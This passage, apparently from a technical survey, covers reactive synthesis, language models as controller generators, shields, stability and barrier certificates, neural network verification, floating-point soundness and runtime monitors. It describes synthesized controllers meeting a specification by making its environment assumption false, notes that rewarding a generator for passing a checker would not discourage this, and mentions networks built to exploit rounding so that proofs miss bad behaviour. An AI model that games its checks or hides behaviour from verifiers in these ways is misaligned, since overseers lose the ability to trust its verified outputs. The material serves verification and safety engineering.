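Suppose every request needs a grant in the same step. The first two formulas become G (*r1* → *g1*) and G (*r2* → *g2*), and the third stays the same. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) uses this version of the arbiter. If both requests arrive together, the controller breaks the specification whether it issues two grants or refuses one. No controller can prevent the requests from arriving together, so the specification is unrealizable.

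The specification is not contradictory, however, since a run in which the requests never coincide can satisfy all three formulas. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) separates specifications that contradict themselves from those that no controller can satisfy for every sequence of inputs. A synthesis tool can explain the second kind of failure by returning a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to choose inputs that make any controller violate the specification. Here the counter-strategy is to raise both requests at the first step.

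To make the specification realizable, the engineer can assume that requests never coincide:

> If G not (*r1* and *r2*), then all three guarantees hold.

A controller that copies each request to the matching grant now satisfies the specification. But the assumption covers the whole run, so a single pair of simultaneous requests makes it false, and from then on the specification no longer constrains the controller. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) shows this in a similar arbiter that has one step to respond. After one pair of simultaneous requests, both grants stay off forever, whatever the clients do later. The paper's synthesis method instead produces an arbiter that discards one of the two requests and then continues normally.

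### Making the assumption false

The arbiter can't influence what its clients request, but many controllers do influence their environment. They can satisfy a specification by making its assumption about the environment false.

Bloem and colleagues give an example with one client. The assumption is that the client makes infinitely many requests but never repeats one before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that each request gets a grant at the next step. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification. The client has to wait forever after its first request, so it can't make infinitely many requests, and the assumption fails.

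Synthesis tools regularly produce controllers like this. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells. The first robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often, under the assumption that the second robot, which is part of the environment, visits the other two corners infinitely often and so can't block the passage between the corners forever. A sensible controller waits for the second robot to pass. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced a controller that sometimes drives the first robot into the lower left corner and leaves it there. The second robot can then never reach that corner again, which breaks the assumption, so the first robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

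Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, saw the same thing happen on a real machine, a forklift that had to keep delivering cargo between stations. They assumed that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the forklift stands still, and that driving forward eventually takes it away from a station. An early controller drove the forklift forward at a station and, if it was still there one step later, stopped it forever. The stationary forklift never left the station, which made the second assumption false. They could find the cause because this controller had only 80 states. Their final controllers had about 3,000, too many to inspect by hand.

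Slugs has no aims of its own and blocked the second robot only because blocking satisfied the formula. Rewarding a generator for passing the model checker would not discourage such blocking either, since the model checker would accept the result.

One defence is to test the assumption first. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires an assumption to be realizable for the environment, meaning that some environment can keep it true whatever the controller does. An engineer can check this by swapping the roles of the controller and the environment in an ordinary synthesis tool. The arbiter's assumption passes because clients can always avoid simultaneous requests. The assumption about the waiting client fails because it depends on the controller's grants.

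The assumption about the second robot also fails this test, although a sensible controller exists for that maze. Majumdar and colleagues therefore require only that, at every point in the run, the environment can still fulfil its assumption. Their algorithm finds the controller that waits, and the computation it needs in the worst case grows at the same rate as for the usual method. Linear temporal logic can't express this requirement, because its formulas are evaluated on one run at a time and the requirement depends on what the environment could still do. For the same reason, the logic can't compare two runs.

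An assumption can also fail when the controller does nothing to violate it. Maoz and Ringert saw this happen with two forklift controllers, both of which satisfied their specifications. For the first, they assumed that turning would always clear the forklift's view by the next step, but in a corner of the room the forklift turned, faced another wall and stopped. For a later version, they assumed that the forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations. Unstable distance readings broke that assumption, and the forklift then drove on without stopping for any obstacles.

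### The cost of synthesis and of checking

For full linear temporal logic, synthesis time can grow doubly exponentially with the length *n* of the formula, roughly as 2 to the power 2^*n*. At that rate, increasing *n* by one squares the time. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that no algorithm avoids such growth in the worst case.

Engineers often use a restricted part of the logic called GR(1), short for General Reactivity of rank 1. Its assumptions and guarantees can contain only:

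- conditions on the first step;
- conditions that relate each step to the next, such as "the two grants never coincide";
- conditions of the form G F *p*, which must hold infinitely often.

"Every request from client 1 eventually gets a grant" has none of these forms, but an extra variable *w1* can stand for "client 1 is still waiting". A request without a grant makes *w1* true, a grant makes it false, and otherwise it keeps its value. These rules relate each step to the next, as GR(1) allows. The requirement then becomes G F not *w1*, because a request that never got a grant would keep *w1* true forever.

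The time for GR(1) synthesis grows with the product of the number of G F assumptions, the number of G F guarantees and the square of the number of states. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. One version of the forklift specification had 23 such variables, including those the tool added, so it had about 8 million states. An ordinary laptop still took 0.2 seconds to decide that the specification was realizable and 1.8 seconds to build the controller, because the algorithm handles large sets of states together.

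Model checking a finished controller is much easier in theory than synthesizing one, because the model checker examines only the controller it receives, while synthesis has to find one that works or show that none exists. The memory that model checking needs grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit and the formula, although the time can still grow exponentially.

### Language models compared with synthesis tools

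The annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, provides a standard set of tasks. *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019) reports that the competition has had a track for full linear temporal logic since 2016.

In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) compared two language models with specialised tools on these tasks and three other sets. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the same prompt repeatedly until an answer passed the checker or the time ran out, usually after ten minutes. They asked GPT-5 once per task, with a medium reasoning setting and a limit on output length. Neither model received any counterexamples.

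| Task | Number of tasks | Specialised tool | Qwen, repeated attempts | GPT-5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers from temporal logic | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 50 | 229 |
| Programs within a grammar | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 96 | 143 |
| Distributed protocols with gaps | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 102 | 136 |
| Recursive functions with gaps | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 39 | 41 |

The 433 controller tasks were all those in the SYNTCOMP 2025 set that the organisers had marked as realizable. The tool ltlsynt had solved the most tasks in that competition, and its method guarantees correct results. Egolf and colleagues still checked the 396 controllers it produced with the model checker nuXmv, which confirmed 354 and ran out of time on the other 42. Checking a controller can therefore take longer than synthesising it, even though synthesis is harder in the worst case.

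The output format made a large difference. In AIGER, which describes a circuit as a numbered list of logic gates, GPT-5 solved 150 tasks and Qwen solved 4. The table gives their results in SMV, a format closer to ordinary program code. SMV can describe a machine that gets stuck. If such a machine has no endless runs, it satisfies every formula about them. To prevent this, Egolf and colleagues ran nuXmv with an option that requires every state to have a next state.

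In the protocol tasks, the models filled in missing conditions for one or two actions of a system of several computers. Each answer had to follow a given grammar, and a model checker tested it for a fixed number of computers. When Egolf and colleagues dropped the grammar requirement, GPT-5 solved 149 tasks, more than the specialised tool. In the tasks on recursive functions over lists and trees, the checker only searched for counterexamples, so passing it was weaker evidence than a proof. Asking again without feedback had limits, since on one of these tasks Qwen produced only two different programs in 516 attempts.

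The tools were usually much faster than GPT-5. For the controllers they solved, ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average and GPT-5 took 107. The 433 queries to GPT-5 cost about nine cents each.

These figures show what a user gets by asking GPT-5 once. They are weaker evidence of what it could do, because only 40 of its 204 failures with SMV controllers were controllers found to break their specifications. In 72 cases GPT-5 reached its output limit before giving an answer. Another 51 answers had syntax errors, and the model checker ran out of time on the other 41, some of which may have been correct. Given an error message or counterexample, GPT-5 might have repaired some of its answers. The experiment also could not show whether a model can recognise an impossible task, because every controller task had a solution.

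### Results with counterexamples

Two months later, *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on all 1,586 tasks from the same competition. For each task, the model wrote either a controller or a counter-strategy meant to show that the specification was unrealizable. The model checker can verify both, so it can reject a false claim that a task is impossible as well as a faulty controller. If a check failed, the model received the counterexample and tried again, up to twice.

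| System | First attempt | After one counterexample | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

Even without feedback, GPT-5.5 beat the winning tool, solving 640 realizable and 752 unrealizable tasks on its first attempts. Schmitt and colleagues list GPT-5's earlier score as 229 out of 1,586, but Egolf and colleagues tried only 433 tasks, so the improvement over GPT-5 is smaller than it looks. Much of GPT-5.5's success depended on how long it reasoned, and with reasoning switched off it solved only 123 tasks.

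Checking is now the bottleneck. *Natural Synthesis* reports that a significant share of the unsolved tasks failed because the model checker reached its ten-minute limit, so the AI models may have found more correct controllers than the table shows.

The specialised tools have improved as well. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) reports that its new tool solves significantly more competition tasks than ltlsynt. The language models' lead over the best current tool may therefore be smaller than their lead over the 2025 winner.

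Schmitt and colleagues also asked for designs that work for any number of clients. No procedure can decide in general whether such a design is correct, so they checked each one for particular numbers of clients. In the best result, designs for about 38 of 57 tasks passed. Passing does not prove that a design works for every number of clients, but once a user fixes the number, the model checker can give a full guarantee for that case.

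A controller can be reused in different environments, with a separate check for each. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) tests this in grid worlds where the result of an action is partly random. A language model writes a list of rules, and a probabilistic model checker calculates whether they succeed often enough in a given world. The rules passed in about 90% of worlds that the language model had not seen, compared with at most 77% for the other methods. Checking stored rules was 15 to 103 times as fast as synthesizing a new controller for each world.

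### Shields

When the policy that chooses actions is too large to verify, or its developers keep changing it, engineers can leave it unverified and place a shield between it and the machine. A shield is a small synthesized controller that lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones.

One example is the arbiter with a deadline from *Safety Synthesis Sans Specification* (2020), which must grant each of *n* clients' requests within *n* − 1 steps. With two clients, the grant must come in the same step as the request or in the next one. For client 1, this is written G (*r1* → (*g1* or X *g1*)). As before, the arbiter must never grant both clients in the same step.

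To build the shield, a synthesis tool solves the game:

1. It describes each state by the clients whose requests are left over from the previous step. There are four possibilities: neither client, client 1, client 2, or both.
2. It removes the state with both left over, because both would need a grant at once.
3. It then looks for any remaining state from which the environment can force the game into a removed one. If one client is left over, the controller can grant that client, and at most the other's new request remains. If neither is left over and both make requests, the controller can grant one of them. The tool therefore removes nothing more.

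In a larger game, the tool repeats the last step until nothing more drops out. The shield then permits only the outputs that keep the game in the remaining states:

| Left over | New requests | Grants that the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | Any | Client 1 only |
| Client 2 | Any | Client 2 only |
| Neither | Both | Exactly one client |
| Neither | One or none | One client or neither |

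Suppose the policy is a neural network that estimates which client's work is more urgent. When both clients make requests and no request is left over from an earlier step, the network chooses which client goes first. If it proposes no grant at all, no rule is broken yet, but the next step would require two grants. The shield therefore grants one client immediately. A filter that checked only the current step for broken rules would intervene too late.

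The guarantee holds even if the policy is hostile, as long as the policy can act only through the shield. It doesn't mean the policy does its job well, since a network that always favoured the less urgent client would still pass. The deadline matters because, as Bloem and colleagues note, nobody can observe at any particular moment that an "eventually" requirement has failed, so a simple shield for the original arbiter would have no fixed point at which to step in.

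The shield needs accurate sensors and memory to track the current state, but it needs no information about how the policy works. It also needs a model of every move the environment can make. If the designers had wrongly assumed that requests never coincide, the tool would have left out the third row of the table. The policy could then refuse two simultaneous requests, and the shield would have no safe action at the next step. Allowing for more moves prevents such failures but makes the shield override the policy more often, and sometimes makes a shield impossible. For example, if every request needs an immediate grant, a shield is possible only if the designers assume that requests never coincide. For a vehicle, whose position and speed vary continuously, the model must also predict how far each action can carry the vehicle before the shield can act again.

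## How is a controller for a physical system, or a neural controller, checked?

The two-client arbiter has only a few states, so a model checker can go through them all. A physical machine's state consists of quantities such as position and speed, which can take infinitely many values. To prove a claim about every possible motion, engineers look for a function of the state that can change in only one direction as the machine moves. The generator can supply this function along with the controller, and the checker must then confirm a few inequalities about it.

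### Lyapunov functions

Let *x* be a machine's error, the amount by which it is off its intended position. Suppose that the error grows at a rate equal to its own size, and that a controller can push back with an input *u*:

> d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*

With no control, the error doubles about every 0.7 seconds. A generator proposes the controller *u* = −2*x*, which turns the equation into d*x*/d*t* = −*x*. The specification is asymptotic stability, which means that if the machine starts close to its intended position, it stays close and the error shrinks to zero.

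The usual certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function *V*, which behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum that friction slowly brings to rest. If the machine with its controller moves according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*), then *V* must satisfy three conditions:

> *V*(0) = 0
>
> *V*(*x*) > 0 for every *x* other than 0
>
> d*V*/d*t* = ∇*V*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) < 0 for every *x* other than 0

The gradient ∇*V* gives the slope of *V* in each direction, so its product with *f* is the rate at which *V* changes as the machine moves. For *V* = *x*², the first two conditions hold. The gradient is 2*x*, so d*V*/d*t* = 2*x* · (−*x*) = −2*x*², which is negative for every *x* except 0. The controller therefore meets the specification.

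In this example, solving the equation also shows that the error shrinks as e^(−*t*). Most nonlinear systems have no such formula, but the three conditions can still be checked because they don't mention the machine's path. Finding *V* is the hard part. No method finds one for every nonlinear system (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, *Hyperlyve*, 2026), and engineers usually construct *V* by hand from the physics (*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, 2025).

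If the conditions hold only within a limited region, the proof covers only starting states in a set of the form *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* that lies wholly inside that region. A machine that starts elsewhere might leave the region before it settles. For the proof to cover all starting states, *V* must also grow without limit as *x* does.

### Barrier certificates

A stable machine can still hit a wall on its way to rest. To rule this out, engineers use a barrier certificate *B*, which separates the starting states from the unsafe ones:

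> *B*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every starting state
>
> *B*(*x*) < 0 for every unsafe state
>
> d*B*/d*t* > 0 wherever *B*(*x*) = 0

The machine would have to cross the boundary where *B* = 0 to reach an unsafe state, but *B* is rising there, so the machine can only move back inside. A barrier certificate serves the same purpose for a moving machine as a loop invariant does for a program.

Suppose the machine above starts with an error of at most 0.5 in either direction, and any error of 2 or more is unsafe. The function *B* = 1 − *x*² is positive in every starting state and negative in the unsafe states. On the boundary, where *B* = 0, *x* is 1 or −1, and d*B*/d*t* = −2*x* · (−*x*) = 2.

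In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose both the controller and the certificate. One example is a system with two state variables and a cosine in its equations. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2), and each of its two control inputs must lie between −1 and 1. The language model proposed two short fractions as the controller and *B* = 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂² as the barrier.

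SMT solvers quickly confirmed the limits on the inputs and the first two conditions on *B*. Only one could handle the cosine in the third condition, and it ran out of time. A language model then wrote a Lean proof of that condition, which the kernel accepted on the third attempt. The proof splits d*B*/d*t* on the boundary into three parts. The controller contributes at least 1, the interaction between the two variables at least −0.7, and the cosine term at least 0, so *B* rises at a rate of at least 0.3.

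### Random disturbances

Wind or uneven ground can push a machine the wrong way at any step, so engineers can't require *V* to fall every time. They can require it to fall on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate of this kind, the reach-avoid supermartingale. It proves that, with probability at least *p*, the machine reaches a target set and stays out of the unsafe states until then. The conditions are:

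1. *V* is never negative.
2. *V* is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. *V* is at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the target where *V* is at most 1/(1 − *p*), the expected value of *V* after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount *ε* > 0.

*V* behaves like the number of coins held by a gambler who starts with at most one and plays games that lose money on average. The chance that *V* ever reaches 1/(1 − *p*) is at most 1 − *p*. Since *V* can't fall below zero, the average loss can't continue forever, so the machine must eventually reach the target unless *V* first climbs to 1/(1 − *p*).

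For example, suppose a machine doubles its error at each step, the controller subtracts 1.5 times the error, and a random disturbance *w* has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If the current error is *x*, the next error is 0.5*x* + *w*. The machine starts with an error of at most 1, the target is an error of at most 0.2, and an error of 4 or more is unsafe. With *V* = *x*², the expected next value of *V* is 0.25*x*² + 0.01. Outside the target, *x*² is more than 0.04, so *V* falls on average by 0.75*x*² − 0.01, which is more than 0.02. In the unsafe states, *V* is at least 16. Setting 1/(1 − *p*) = 16 gives *p* = 15/16, or about 94%.

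A guarantee of 99.9999% requires *V* to rise from 1 to at least 1,000,000 between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Such a steep function is hard to check, because many verifiers test *V* at a grid of points and then bound how much it can change between them. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) work with the logarithm of *V*, which rises only from 0 to about 14, and consistently verify guarantees as high as 99.9999%.

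### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

For harder systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as *V*. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training uses the same kind of loop as counterexample-guided synthesis. A learner adjusts *V* to satisfy the conditions at a sample of states, and a verifier searches for states that violate them and adds any it finds to the sample. If the verifier runs out of time before proving that no violation exists, the result is inconclusive, as *VeRecycle* (2025) points out.

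Hyperlyve, a verifier by Yarbrough and colleagues, uses the fact that a ReLU network is made of flat pieces. For example, ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) equals |*x*|, which has two flat pieces. The function *V* = |*x*| also proves that the controller *u* = −2*x* is stable. To the right of zero, *V* has slope 1 and d*V*/d*t* = −*x*, and to the left it has slope −1 and d*V*/d*t* = *x*, so d*V*/d*t* is negative on both sides.

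Hyperlyve lists all the pieces and checks them in parallel. *V* is lowest at a corner of each flat piece, so the verifier needs to test *V* > 0 only at the corners. The slope of *V* is constant within each piece, which makes d*V*/d*t* much easier to bound. One test system has two state variables and no polynomial Lyapunov function. An early network with eight neurons divided the region into 16 pieces and violated the conditions in ten of them. With two layers of eight neurons, the loop found a valid function in about eight seconds.

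Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking such a function is co-NP-complete. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case, but many practical cases are much easier than the worst case.

A language model can replace the learner and write *V* as a formula. Cao and colleagues tested this on 105 problems about stability and safety. The model could not change the conditions, and the agent that wrote Lean proofs could edit only the proofs. Their system verified certificates for 81 of the problems, compared with 63 when it used only the model's first proposal. SMT solvers and Lean each confirmed some certificates that the other could not. Of the 40 verified certificates for systems with non-polynomial equations, SMT solvers could confirm 18 without Lean, and Lean could confirm 34 without SMT solvers.

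Of the 51 problems that at least one of five older tools supported, the older tools together verified 19 and the new system verified 40. Older tools often relax the conditions, for example by leaving out a small region around the origin. When Cao and colleagues applied the exact conditions, only 11 of the 19 results still held.

### How a verifier bounds a neural network

A neural network may also be the controller. The verifier then needs to know which outputs the network can produce over a whole range of inputs. Consider a network with two neurons and one input between 0 and 2:

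> *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

Interval arithmetic calculates a lowest and highest value for each part separately. ReLU(*x*) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(*x* − 1) in [0, 1], so *y* lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. These bounds are correct but too wide, since *y* rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. The method doesn't account for both parts depending on the same *x*. The lower bound of −1 combines the first part's lowest value, which occurs at *x* = 0, with the second part's highest value, which occurs at *x* = 2.

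A verifier can split the range at *x* = 1, where the second neuron switches on, and keep each neuron's output as an expression in *x*:

| Range of *x* | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 1) | *y* from intervals | *y* from expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | *x* | 0 | [0, 1] | *x*, so [0, 1] |
| 1 to 2 | *x* | *x* − 1 | [0, 2] | *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 |

The two cases together give the true range, [0, 1]. In the second case, intervals alone would still give too wide a range, so the verifier needs the expressions as well as the split.

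Splitting on a neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. To avoid this, a verifier can bound the neuron's output between two straight lines. For *x* between 0 and 2, ReLU(*x* − 1) is at most *x*/2 and at least *x* − 1. Therefore *y* = *x* − ReLU(*x* − 1) is at least *x* − *x*/2, which is never negative, and at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. These bounds give the true range of *y*, 0 to 1, without any split. A lower line of 0 is also valid, but it shows only that *y* ≤ *x*, which allows values up to 2.

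The choice of line therefore matters, and the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes automatically to make the bounds as tight as it can. If the bounds still don't show whether the property holds, it uses branch and bound, which splits the range of inputs to a neuron or to the whole network into cases and bounds each one separately, with many cases running in parallel on a graphics processor.

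### VNN-COMP

Researchers have compared such verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 groups. Each question was whether a network's output meets a condition for every input in a given set. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The best tool in each group scored 100.

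| Tool | Score | Conditions proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the questions. It had also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, listed NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

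Vibecheck, a checker new in 2026, nearly matched the best one in the world. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8, so a general AI model wrote most of it.

Its clean record is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verdict that a condition holds comes with no proof that others can check. The organisers treat that verdict as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false one can go unnoticed. They partly make up for this with two groups of questions, one containing hidden counterexamples that are hard to find and the other encoding logic puzzles with known answers. In the longer term, they want to require proofs.

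The number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a network is a poor guide to how hard a verification question about it is. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it vary only one pixel of an image. One group of control problems has two to six state variables and uses networks with only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but the condition must hold throughout the state space. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

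### Neural controllers in a closed loop

A controller's output changes the machine's state, which becomes its next input, so loose bounds get worse at every step. If the first machine runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, its next error is *x* + 0.1(*x* + *u*). When *x* is between −1 and 1, *u* = −2*x* is between −2 and 2. A verifier that treats the two ranges as independent concludes that the next error is between −1.3 and 1.3, and after ten steps its bound on the size of the error is nearly 14. Each step actually multiplies the error by 0.9, so after ten steps its size is at most 0.35.

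Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, avoid much of this growth by keeping linear expressions across the network, the machine's equations and successive time steps. They tested their verifier, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems, including four in which the controller doesn't meet its specification. CLIPPER certified six of the other eight. Neither CLIPPER nor the five tools they compared it with could certify a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) with 12 state variables.

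Neural controllers with such proofs were still small in 2026:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | 4 layers of 64 neurons | Stability within a fixed region |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 layers of 64 neurons | Meets its specification for 30 steps |
| Quadrotor that follows a path | 10 | 2 layers of 32 neurons | Nearby motions draw together within a region |

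The arm example comes from Yarbrough and colleagues, and attitude control is one of the problems Akinwande and colleagues solved. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained the quadrotor's controller and its certificate together.

CLIPPER took 3.5 seconds for the attitude controller, while the arm took 53 minutes. But the arm's guarantee has no time limit, and the 53 minutes include the search for a Lyapunov function. Running time also depends on more than the number of state variables. Hyperlyve took 77 seconds to certify an epidemic model with ten state variables and no neural controller.

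The computation needed for branch and bound still tends to grow rapidly with the number of state variables, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) warns that large systems can become intractable. One way to limit this computation is to certify a small region first and then extend it outwards one ring at a time, as in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026).

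### Extracting a simpler controller

Engineers can also train a model that is easier to check to imitate the network, then deploy that model instead. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which does this with a decision tree. A series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, determines the tree's action. A verifier can treat each path through the tree as a separate case.

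A tree trained only to copy the network's recorded actions tends to fail, because its small mistakes lead to states that the network never visited. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records what the network would do in each state the tree reaches, and retrains the tree on those actions. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences. In a version of the video game Pong that supplied positions and speeds instead of images, the tree matched the network's perfect score. Bastani and colleagues also proved the tree correct for a simplified version of the game.

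On harder tasks, replacing a neural network with a program can reduce performance somewhat. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that imitate a network trained to drive a simulated racing car. On one track the program took about 62 seconds per lap and the network about 54, but the program steered more smoothly and handled unfamiliar tracks better.

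A newer method keeps the network as the controller and uses a simpler approximation only in the proof. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems based on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. In each part of the state space, a linear formula approximates the network with an allowed margin of error. A verifier then checks that the network stays within this margin. If it does, a proof about the formulas that allows for the margin also covers the network, which can then be used with no loss of performance.

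A general AI model may make extraction unnecessary. In the example from Cao and colleagues, the language model wrote the controller as two fractions, so nobody had to train a network first.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about neural networks assume real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. The order of the additions can change the result, and different machines may add a network's terms in different orders.

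*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the deployed network is therefore a different mathematical object from the one that verifiers analyse. An attacker could design a network whose bad behaviour depends on how the deployed system rounds, and a proof about real numbers wouldn't rule it out. Verifying at higher precision wouldn't help unless the deployed network also ran at that precision.

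VNN-COMP had a similar difficulty because it allowed small errors in counterexamples. One tool could prove a condition while another found an apparent violation, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the specification exactly. If the output meets it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that proved the condition.

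With sound rounding, a verifier accounts for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. The deployed network can also make rounding errors, so the verifier must widen the bounds further to cover them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends modelling the arithmetic of both the verifier and the network, or using quantized networks, whose restricted numbers avoid floating-point errors.

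Some guarantees tolerate more error than others. Suppose that rounding changes the first controller's output by *e*, so that d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *e*. On the boundary of the barrier *B* = 1 − *x*², d*B*/d*t* is then at least 2 − 2|*e*|, so the safety proof holds for any error smaller than 1. The stability proof, which uses *V* = *x*², is more fragile because d*V*/d*t* = −2*x*² + 2*xe* is sure to be negative only when |*x*| is larger than |*e*|. The machine therefore comes to within about |*e*| of its intended position but may never reach it exactly.

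### A wrong model of the machine

Errors in the equations of motion can be much larger than rounding errors. If the machine really follows d*x*/d*t* = 2.5*x* + *u*, the error *x* grows under the control *u* = −2*x*, although the proof about the original equation is still valid.

Timing can cause the same failure. The proof assumes that the controller responds continuously, but a digital controller reads the sensor at intervals and holds its output in between. If the first machine's controller acts every *τ* seconds, each interval multiplies the error by 2 − e^*τ*. With *τ* = 0.1 this is about 0.89, so the error shrinks. With *τ* = 1.2 it is about −1.32, so the machine overshoots further each time. CLIPPER's proofs make a related simplification by replacing continuous motion with a series of steps.

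Engineers can make a proof more robust by covering a range of possible machines. For d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*, the same controller and *V* give d*V*/d*t* = 2(*a* − 2)*x*². This is negative for every *a* below 2, so engineers don't need to know the exact value of *a*.

Engineers can also check the model while the machine runs. In *ModelPlex* (2016), Mitsch and Platzer derive run-time monitors from a verified model. The method also proves that the model allows every change of state that passes the monitor. As long as all observed changes pass, the model's safety proof applies to the real run.

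Suppose the model allows a disturbance of up to 0.1, so that d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *d* with |*d*| ≤ 0.1. Under this model, an error of 0.5 must shrink to between about 0.443 and 0.462 after 0.1 seconds. The machine with *a* = 2.5 would have an error of at least 0.515 by then, so the monitor would raise an alarm. ModelPlex can also check a controller's decisions before the machine carries them out, so the controller does not need to be verified.

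*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which can bring a machine to safety after an alarm. It pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. A small decision module lets the complex controller run while the simple one could still recover the machine, and switches to the simple one before recovery becomes impossible. Unlike a shield, which corrects single actions, Simplex hands over control entirely. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses the control laws of the older 747.

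The switching point follows from the equations. Suppose that the first machine's input is limited to between −1 and 1. Once the error reaches 1, even the strongest push can't reduce it. If the decision module acts every 0.1 seconds, the complex controller could push in the worst direction until the next check. An error of *x* could then grow to (*x* + 1)e^0.1 − 1, which stays below 1 only if *x* is less than about 0.81. The module must therefore switch away from the complex controller before the error reaches that value.

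This calculation depends on the model too. If *a* is really 1.5, the simple controller can recover only from errors below 0.67, so switching at 0.81 is too late. To cover every machine with *a* up to 1.5, the module would have to switch at about 0.48, which leaves the complex controller a much smaller range of errors in which to operate.

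## Is it better to verify the compiler or to check each translation?

A compiler usually translates the programs and controllers in the preceding sections from source code into machine code. A proof about the source code applies to the machine code only if the translation preserves the program's meaning, and ordinary compilers sometimes change it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a C function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The function should return 0, for false, but one release of Ubuntu Linux included a version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, that compiled it to return 1 at every optimization setting.

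### Refinement and undefined behaviour

A translation is correct if the new program refines the old one, meaning that the old program allows every behaviour of the new one. The two need not match exactly. For example, C lets the compiler choose the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated.

Compilers have much more freedom where the source program has undefined behaviour, which means it does something the language gives no meaning, such as reading through a null pointer. The 1999 C standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. If a run of the source program reaches one of them, the compiled program may do anything, and compilers use this freedom to produce faster code.

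One kind is overflow in signed integers. Suppose *x* is a 32-bit integer, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647, and a program tests whether *x* + 1 > *x*:

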